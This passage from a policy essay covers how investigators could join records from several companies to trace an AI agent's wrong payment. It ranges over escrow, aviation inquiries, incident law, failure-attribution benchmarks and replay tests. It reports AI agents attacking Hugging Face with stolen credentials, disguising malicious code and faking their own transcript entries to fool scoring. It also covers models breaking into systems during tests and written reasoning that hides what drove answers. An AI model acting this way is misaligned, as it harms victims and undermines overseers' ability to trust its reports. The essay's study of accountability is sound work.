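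A variant of this method already warns people about leaked passwords. In 2019, Google described a version for Chrome that checks a login against a list of stolen ones without revealing the login to Google.

The method has two weaknesses for investigators. First, D could list all 100,000 possible order numbers and see which ones matched. Unlike with hashes, though, it couldn't do this without sending the list to B, which could refuse any list longer than expected. Second, comparing every pair of companies becomes unmanageable as their number grows, because 1,000 companies form 499,500 pairs. A company would therefore still need some reason to suspect a particular partner.

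### Joining logs inside secure hardware

Private set intersection finds exact matches, but an investigator may also need to compare times, allow for clock errors or follow a chain through four companies. A program can do these tasks inside a processor's protected area, which keeps even the machine's owner from reading the data.

1. A to D agree on a program that joins their logs and reports the chain for one disputed order.
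2. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running.
3. Each company checks the statement and sends its encrypted log, with a key that only that program can use.
4. The program outputs the chain for the order and erases everything else.

The messaging service Signal has used protected hardware since 2017 to find which of a user's contacts have accounts. It had concluded that hashing phone numbers would not hide them.

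The four companies would have to trust the processor's maker as well as the program. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracts secrets from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so B should not host it. The program's output can also reveal too much if queries are unlimited, because a company could run the program on every order number and soon rebuild the central database.

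### Who could hold the records

Whoever holds the records, or shares of the keys that decrypt them, needs a reason both to protect the records and to open them when the conditions for release are met.

| Holder | Incentives | Breach risk | Surveillance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can require deposits, but may not care about one wrong payment | One large target if it holds readable logs | Highest, since it could search for unrelated offences | Taxpayers or fees |
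| Industry body | Understands the systems, but its members may protect each other | Also one large target | Members could learn about rivals' customers | Members may fight over shares |
| Insurer | Wants the facts before paying, but may gain from blaming its own customer | Smaller, since each holds only its customers' records | Could use logs to set prices | Premiums |
| Independent trust | Has no stake in the outcome, but also no power to make companies take part | Depends on whether it can afford good security | Limited by its founding rules | Fees or donations |

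The CAT's history gives some evidence about two of these holders. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade group SIFMA, blames flawed governance and funding for the system's "insular decision making" and cost overruns. SIFMA has a stake in the matter because its members pay part of the bill, but the SEC also found that control by 29 owners had made the system hard to administer. Moving the CAT to the SEC would end that problem but put a detailed record of private trading in the government's hands, which is easier to defend if names are removed first.

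One model for the trust comes from aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots on behalf of the US regulator since 1976. NASA removes the names and cannot punish anyone, so pilots have less reason to stay silent. This arrangement is better suited to learning from mistakes than to deciding who pays for them, because an investigator of the wrong payment needs the names.

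With split keys, no single holder has to be fully trustworthy, but holders with the same interests could agree to open a record improperly or keep it shut. If B named three of its own suppliers as holders, its customers would gain little protection. A better choice might be A's insurer, B's insurer and an independent trust, with any two able to open the record of an order. The insurers would usually be on opposite sides of a claim, and neither could block an opening that the other and the trust supported.

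For ordinary orders, a query along the chain seems the best value, because companies bear most of the cost only when something goes wrong. Sealed records are worth adding for payments, where B has a motive to change its story. A central database makes sense mainly when a regulator must look for patterns across many companies before anyone complains, as with market manipulation.

### Designs made for AI logs

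Proposals for AI systems mostly address what to record and leave open who should hold the records. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry a standard recorder for accident investigators, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Researchers have since built prototypes for robots. Such a box would preserve B's record of the order, but an investigator would still need the boxes from A, C and D.

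*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to describing a shared system. It considers identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses how companies that supply computing power or tools could help collect this information when users run agents themselves. The paper warns that gathering so much information could harm privacy and concentrate power. It does not specify a database or a set of key holders.

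| Arrangement | In use elsewhere | For agents' logs |
|---|---|---|
| Central database | US securities | Design only |
| Query along the chain | US telephone calls | Possible with ordinary logs, but no standing coordinator or common deadline |
| Encrypted receipts in a public log | Public logs for website certificates, without encryption | Sello, a prototype tested with a simulated log |
| Split-key deposits | Protection of companies' own master keys | Design only |
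| Private set intersection | Checks for leaked passwords | Design only |
| Joint analysis in secure hardware | Signal's contact search | Design only |

Sello comes closest to a working escrow, but it encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner alone. If B loses its key or refuses to use it, nobody else can open B's receipts. Splitting the key among outside holders would fix this, but B would no longer decide alone who reads the receipts.

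## Investigators' access to confidential records

Companies must agree in advance to pool or seal their records. If companies A to D made no such agreement, whoever investigates the wrong payment needs ordinary logs from four companies that may soon be suing each other. Air accident investigators face a similar problem, since an airline, an aircraft maker and an engine maker may each hold part of the evidence and gain by blaming the others.

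### Rival companies in one investigation

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, maintains, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all relevant evidence. Any country that holds relevant information must hand it over when the lead country asks.

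In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads accident investigations. It has only about 400 staff, so it uses a "party system", inviting organizations that can supply technical experts and whose employees, products or activities played a part in the accident. These experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator and can see the information their group collects. Companies may not send their lawyers or insurers. They may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

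The NTSB can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, and ask a federal court to enforce them. In 2024, while the NTSB was investigating a panel that had blown out of a Boeing 737 in flight, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the agency's evidence and said it would use subpoenas to get the records it needed.

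The same case shows that a subpoena can't produce records that don't exist. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Boeing also had no record of its staff removing the panel at the factory.

An investigator of the wrong payment could bring together one engineer from each of A to D to join the logs. C's engineer would probably notice if B's engineer misread an entry in C's log. But all four would have employers to protect. *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the research organization RAND did for the NTSB in the late 1990s, warned of this conflict of interest in the party system.

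### Findings without blame

Under Annex 13, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it must not assign blame or liability. US law supports this by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits over damages. Victims can still sue, and they can use the facts that NTSB staff collected, but they have to prove fault themselves.

Cockpit recordings have extra protection. The NTSB is not allowed to release the audio, and it publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. A court can give a party to a lawsuit more than this only if a fair trial requires it, and the court must restrict who hears the recording.

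Similar rules could cover an agent's prompts and reasoning. B would show the investigator all of these records, and the investigator would publish only the passages about the choice of supplier. But there is less reason to keep these records from a court than there is for cockpit recordings. Pilots might speak less freely if they expected strangers to hear them, whereas keeping an agent's reasoning secret mainly protects B's trade secrets and its customers' privacy.

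### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US tried a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Its members came from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

The board's best-known review concerned a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read US officials' email. Microsoft cooperated, but the board still blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at the company. Microsoft had said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash, though it had found no such file. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

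So an investigator without compulsory powers can reach harsh conclusions. But Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the US government, and a small company that runs a tool server may not have such a reason.

The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025, the department dismissed all the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies, and had not yet published its findings.

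### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026. Their three investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote the August report on the agents' message board. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data, for a total of six days.

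For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied transcripts from almost every agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300, alongside the more than 70,000 messages and files. If the work had ended after two days, OpenAI's search terms would largely have determined what the investigators saw.

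In July, METR had described what such an investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. The table compares METR's list with what OpenAI provided.

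| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Tests that remove some training data to see its effect | None, for the same reason |

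The agreement listed seven questions on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

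OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and said at the top of their report that they had disclosed every important redaction.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, because they relied on AI to read the transcripts. This reliance caused problems besides missed data. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model that summarized the episode did not make the deception clear.

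### The defence and the objections

Wijk and colleagues think bringing in independent researchers early is valuable, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations. They say OpenAI answered their questions openly, and that nobody could have read so much text in six days without AI. They admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

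That admission is candid, but it also supports the critics' case, because OpenAI chose the investigators and can decide whether to invite them again. NTSB investigators, by contrast, don't need Boeing's goodwill to work on the next crash.

Critics also object to the review's scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, well before the period under review. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised the report but said it barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organization. He wanted to know what the company knew and when, but the agreement excluded that question.

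Later arrangements at Anthropic seem broader. After its models broke into other companies' systems during tests, Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period and that staff could share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October, giving METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems that employees have.

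Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from at least one of these reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly, saying that the company's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. A redaction right therefore doesn't always prevent criticism, especially if the reviewer can disclose its use.

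None of these agreements gave METR any right to other companies' records. An inquiry into the July attack could not make Hugging Face, Modal or the storage provider open their logs.

### What the law requires after an incident

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authority before altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause. The duty probably has little practical effect yet, since the Act's high-risk rules start in December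 2027 at the earliest.

Article 55 already requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reports under the code should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the July attack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

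US states set a higher bar for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

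California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the July attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

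Snow's reading is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before the outside investigators published evidence of deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August report showed that some had faked entries in their own transcripts, though apparently to fool the test's scoring program rather than people. It is arguable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. A regulator needed an investigation's results to judge whether the law required even a report, so Arnold and Llerena think reporting should not depend on such contested facts.

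Reports under these state laws contain little more than a date and a short summary, so a regulator would also need the power to investigate. Probably none of the laws would require anyone to report the wrong payment, because one misdirected payment is not a serious enough harm.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, recommends that lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
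2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

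The first two would have required OpenAI to report more of its early warnings. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over its package store, six days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. But with a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report the takeover. A near-miss rule would need a much shorter deadline, at least for a brief first notice, to help stop an attack.

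The fourth and fifth matter most for joining records, because with them an investigator would know whose logs to request and could expect the companies to have kept them.

### What an investigator should ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a more detailed list of what to preserve. It divides the possible causes of an incident into the system's design, its circumstances, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and identifies information that could be used to test each explanation. It proposes that companies put the less sensitive information in an incident report and keep the rest for investigators who request it.

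| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators | In the wrong-payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs, including reasoning, with times and identifiers | The text of E's page and B's reasoning about the supplier |
| System details | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Records of changes, training information and a secure way to rerun the system | Whether B had just changed its model |
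| Tools | Name, version, abilities and access requirements | Each call and reply, errors, and the tool's state before and after | What C's catalogue listed when B's agent called it |

In the last row, B should record what it can about C's server. B can save each reply, but only C knows what its catalogue contained beforehand. The list is designed mainly for one company's agent, so each company in a chain would have to keep its own version and add an identifier that its neighbours also record.

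Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs them. Agents that make purchases or financial decisions would have a longer default period. The researchers recognize that privacy law and confidentiality agreements may limit how long logs can be kept, and that companies worry about creating evidence against themselves.

### Bills and sharing agreements

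US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it contains the parts of a longer draft bill that deal with oversight of frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". A federal law could also change which reports California receives, because the state's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets officials recognize federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, even if those rules send no reports to California.

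AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement, and its scope is narrow, so it may not give a victim such as Hugging Face the logs of the agents that attacked it.

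### Candour and liability

A company that finds evidence of its own mistake may expect to lose more by reporting it than by staying silent. Let D be the cost of disclosure, including compensation and lost business, q the chance that others discover the incident anyway, and P the extra penalty for having hidden it. If the company cares only about money, it reports when

D < q × (D + P)

Suppose B expects disclosure to cost $10 million and sees a 20% chance of discovery if it stays silent. With no penalty for hiding, silence costs $2 million on average, so B stays silent. A $15 million penalty raises that average to $5 million, which is still less than the cost of disclosure. Even with the penalty, B would have a financial reason to report only if a safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure by more than half.

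If C and D kept records that an investigator could easily match to B's, the chance of discovery might rise to 50%. Silence would then cost B $12.5 million on average, and B would do better to report even without a safe harbour. Companies therefore have more reason to report when their records can be matched, even if they never show them to anyone, because each knows that the others could.

A safe harbour can also harm victims. If reporting the wrong payment freed B from having to compensate the customer, the customer would bear the loss. It seems fairer to reduce the regulator's penalty and keep the customer's right to compensation, though that leaves B with more reason to hide the mistake.

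Aviation also limits the protection it gives people who report their own violations. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. For agents, a safe harbour likewise seems most useful for near misses, where nobody needs compensation and outsiders may never learn of the incident. After serious harm, investigators need the power to demand records.

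That power should apply to both logs made at the time and explanations given later. B's lawyers might reasonably advise its engineers to say little in an interview if a court could use what they said. But protecting B's ordinary logs in the same way, just because an investigator had also seen them, would let B keep evidence out of court by sharing it with the investigator.

### Records in several countries

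Suppose A is in Germany, B in the US, C in India and D in Ireland. The place where an aircraft crashes usually determines which country leads the investigation, but the wrong payment happened in all four countries. The country where the customer suffered the loss could lead, with representatives from the others. Under that rule, Australia would have led the investigation into the breach of its Medicare portal, and the US would have had to supply the relevant information it held about OpenAI's agents.

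No treaty provides for investigators to get confidential records from abroad when they trace actions across AI systems. The existing methods for getting evidence from abroad are mostly for criminal cases and can be slow. A review for the US president in 2013 found that foreign governments' requests for evidence in the US took about ten months on average. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then.

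A quicker first step is to ask only that the records be preserved. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one country can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. A similar rule for agent incidents would keep B's records from being deleted while lawyers argued about who could read them. The company would have less reason to resist because it would reveal nothing at that stage.

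Regulators could then share what they receive. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets EU authorities exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, while some US state laws restrict what the state may pass on. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes setting up a technical channel in advance so that countries could exchange limited evidence before anyone publicly blames a foreign organization.

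Even the aviation system cannot make countries agree. Under Annex 13, participating countries normally have 60 days to comment on a draft report, and the lead country must either amend the report or, if asked, attach the comments. In 2022, Ethiopia's final report on the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX linked only to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments. Because the NTSB had seen the evidence, it was able to publish the current version itself.

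## What a joined trace shows about cause

Suppose investigators have joined every record of the wrong payment. The trace shows that E's agent edited the public page, B's agent read that version, B's order named the wrong supplier, and D paid. The recorded messages link the edit to the payment, but the edit may have made no difference, because B's agent might have found the same supplier in C's catalogue and ignored the page.

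A trace can mislead about cause even when its links are real. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A trace would link the wrong answer to the program's output, even though that output was correct.

### When either cause would have been enough

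The usual test of cause is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would still have happened without the event. It fails when two causes would each have been enough. Say B's agent also had a note in its memory, saved on 5 October, that named the same wrong supplier. Let e be 1 if the page contains E's edit, n be 1 if the note exists, and w be 1 if D pays the wrong supplier. Then

w = max(e, n)

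Both e (the edit) and n (the note) are 1. If either one alone is changed to 0, w is still 1 because of the other. Under the but-for test, then, neither is a cause, even though D would have paid the right supplier if neither had existed.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2005. Their definition lets an investigator change other facts before applying the test, as long as the outcome still happens under those changes when the suspected cause stays in place. If the investigator removes the note, the payment depends on the edit alone, so the edit counts as a cause. The note counts as a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets an investigator only hold other facts as they actually were. Under this version, the edit and the note together are the cause, and each is part of it.

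Holding facts fixed also helps when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose B's agent opens its notes only if the page names no supplier, and without the edit the page would have named none. The agent would then have opened the note and chosen the wrong supplier anyway, so the edit is not a cause under the but-for test. But the trace shows that the agent never opened the note. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the edit, the agent has no reason to choose that supplier, so the edit was a cause and the unopened note was not.

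The trace records the deciding fact here, but it doesn't show the rule that the agent opens its notes only when the page names no supplier. Investigators have to learn such rules from the agent's code or from experiments.

### Finding the failed step from a log

Investigators could start by asking a language model to read the log and identify the agent that caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts labelled each run with the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, and with the agent that took that step. The 126 short runs average about nine steps, and the other 58 are mostly longer, with up to 130 steps.

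Early results were poor. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the best of three simple prompting methods found the right step in 18% of the short runs, while random guessing found it in 19%. Their own method maps how information passes between steps, follows errors along that map, and asks a model to judge, without rerunning anything, which correction would have prevented the failure.

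Newer models do about as well without this help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the question directly to several models from 2026. The paper's percentages imply a sample of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes a score by almost 4 points.

Two other benchmarks use different failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failures from three agent systems and records what each agent received as well as what it produced. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) generates 550 artificial failures, each with 8 to 15 actions and one planted error, and ranks the actions with a formula instead of a language model.

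| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts on Who&When, best scores | 126 short, 58 long | 60%, 48% | 18%, 7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 short, 58 long | 67%, 74% | 50%, 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best scores by any model | 63 short, 28 long | 67%, 82% | 52%, 39% |
| Chen and colleagues, from complete records | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 220 | 67% | 33% |
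| Wang | 550 artificial | Not scored separately | 95% |

AgentTrace's 95% score probably reflects how its artificial failures were built more than how well it would work on real ones. Wang planted 60% of the errors at the second or third step, and a version of the formula that used only a step's position still scored 87%. Wang argues that early decisions also matter most in real systems, but acknowledges that real failures often have several causes.

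Planting errors makes the right answer much more certain. *Who&When Pro* does this on a larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs. Each one replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution methods already score near the maximum on them, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from interactions between agents. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 1,228 runs. Telling a model which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding a check of whether each agent had used its source faithfully raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of runs where they tested it.

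Company A would be in a weaker position than these researchers because it sees only what B's agent sends back. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from agents' outputs alone. When they removed the agents' inputs and the system details from their own records, accuracy in identifying the agent at fault fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%.

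Which step caused a failure also depends on the definition of cause. Suppose C was meant to check every supplier but let the wrong one through. Under Who&When's rule, the cause is B's earlier choice, because correcting it would have saved the order. Chen and colleagues blame the missed check, because the order was recoverable until then. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have more than one correct attribution, and finds that models do well when researchers sample several answers and compare them with several human views.

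A method that identifies the wrong step half the time is too unreliable to settle who pays, but it could give investigators a shortlist of events to test.

### Rerunning the order without E's edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators cannot tell by reading a transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to an earlier state, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue.

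For the wrong payment, B's engineers could restore the purchasing agent to the moment before it read the page. They run it 20 times with version 7, which contains E's edit, and 20 times with version 6, which doesn't. Test copies of C's and D's systems answer its calls, so no money moves. With invented results:

| Page | Runs that pay the wrong supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With E's edit | 16 of 20 | 80% |
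| Without E's edit | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The difference is 65 percentage points, which is an estimate of the causal contribution κ defined by Hu and colleagues. They list replay as one way to approximate κ. With so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be from about 35 to 80 points.

The customer will want to know whether the edit caused this particular payment. About 80 of every 100 orders with the edit go wrong, and at most 15 of those 80 would have gone wrong without it, so the edit was necessary for at least 65 of the 80 errors. If these estimates are right, there is at least an 81% chance (65 of 80) that D would have paid the right supplier without E's edit.

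A single comparison can miss a cause that has a backup. If the note from 5 October also named the wrong supplier, the engineers would need to test all four combinations:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| With the edit | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Without the edit | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Removing only the edit, or only the note, lowers the count from 17 to 16. Removing both lowers it to 3. This is the experimental version of Halpern and Pearl's repair.

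Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other useful changes. The engineers could replace the edit with harmless text of the same length to check whether the edit's content mattered. They could also present the edit's original words as a message from A instead of a public page. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when its apparent source was changed.

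If B's agent read 40 pages, testing each page with 20 runs that leave it out would take 800 runs. At the usual 5% significance level, about two harmless pages would appear to be causes by chance. Testing a shortlist of three pages would take only 60 runs, plus 20 unchanged runs for comparison.

### What replay needs from each company

| Company | What it must save or provide |
|---|---|
| A | The full message to B |
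| B | The exact model version, all prompts and settings, the agent's memory, the pages it read, and every reply from a tool |
| C | The catalogue as it stood on 7 October, and the version of the server software |
| D | A test version of its API that gives the same replies without moving money |
| The website's operator | The page before and after E's edit |
| B's model provider | Continued access to the same model |

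The last item may be the hardest to get. If the provider has retired the model by the time the customer complains, B can replay the order only with a successor, which may react to the edit quite differently from the original.

Saved states can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies had identical hashes and agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every mismatch. The final result was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would not have revealed the fault.

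Language models add randomness. B can rarely control it when the model runs on another company's servers, so B may have to compare error rates over many runs instead of reproducing one run. B should also replay the order unchanged. If only 1 of 20 unchanged replays pays the wrong supplier, either the real payment was a rare accident or the engineers failed to restore something that affected the outcome.

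### The agent's stated reasons

B's log might contain a sentence such as "The wiki lists supplier-31 as the current distributor, so I will order from them." This is evidence that E's edit influenced the order, since an agent that never used the page would be less likely to write it. But the model generated that sentence in the same way as any other text, and it is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the choice.

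In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hints had changed the models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates may differ for current models.

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in small open models. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed failed runs. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, whereas the best prompting method got a correct answer from the model in only 14%. The model's activity therefore contained information that its answers left out. This is indirect evidence about stated reasons, because the model was diagnosing another system's failure rather than explaining its own choice.

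An agent's written reasons are still a good guide to what to test. If the agent credits the page but chooses the same supplier without it, the page probably wasn't needed. The page did matter if removing it lowers the rate of wrong payments by 65 percentage points, even if the agent never mentions it. Investigators also need to know that the text hasn't been altered, since OpenAI's agents changed some of their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face.

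### Dividing responsibility among sixty agents

Some harms can't be traced to a single agent, even with perfect replays. Suppose agents from 100 companies each vote for one of two suppliers on a public page, and B's agent chooses whichever gets more than half of the votes. Sixty vote for the wrong supplier. A joined trace can list all sixty, but changing any one of those votes would still leave a majority of 59, so each of the sixty companies can truthfully say that its vote made no difference.

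Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. If k other votes must change before one vote becomes decisive, that vote's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Here, nine other companies would have to switch before one more switch changed the result, so each of the sixty has a degree of 1/10. Those degrees add up to 6, so they cannot serve as shares of the loss. Hu and colleagues' formula has the opposite problem because it gives each company a contribution of zero, which leaves all the responsibility with institutions such as standards bodies.

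Somebody therefore has to choose a rule for who pays. Splitting a $6,000 loss equally would charge each company $100. A court might instead charge more to companies that knew their votes were unreliable, or let the customer collect the whole sum from any one of them. In 1980, California's Supreme Court ruled on a case about DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often could not find out which manufacturer had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Better records would have identified the manufacturer in that case, but they would not settle who should pay here, because the records of the sixty votes are already complete.

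### Records and the responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users cannot fairly be held responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor control.

Hu and colleagues attribute this gap for AI agents largely to missing records. They also argue that a company that tests how its tool behaves in combination with others pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits. The company's rational choice, in their view, is therefore to test nothing unless regulators require records showing each party's contribution.

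The opposing view is that records describe the gap but don't close it. Even with a perfect trace and replays, investigators might find that every company acted reasonably. They would then know exactly how the payment went wrong but have nobody to blame. A law that made B pay for its agent's mistakes regardless of fault would close the gap with far fewer records. Hu and colleagues' formula partly supports this view, because it depends on what each party should have foreseen, which is a judgment about standards of care.

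The second view seems right about what responsibility consists of, but records change what a company can foresee more than that view allows. Before the first wrong payment, B might reasonably say it did not expect an edited wiki page to redirect an order. B can hardly say the same to the next customer once a joined trace and a replay test have shown that this happened.
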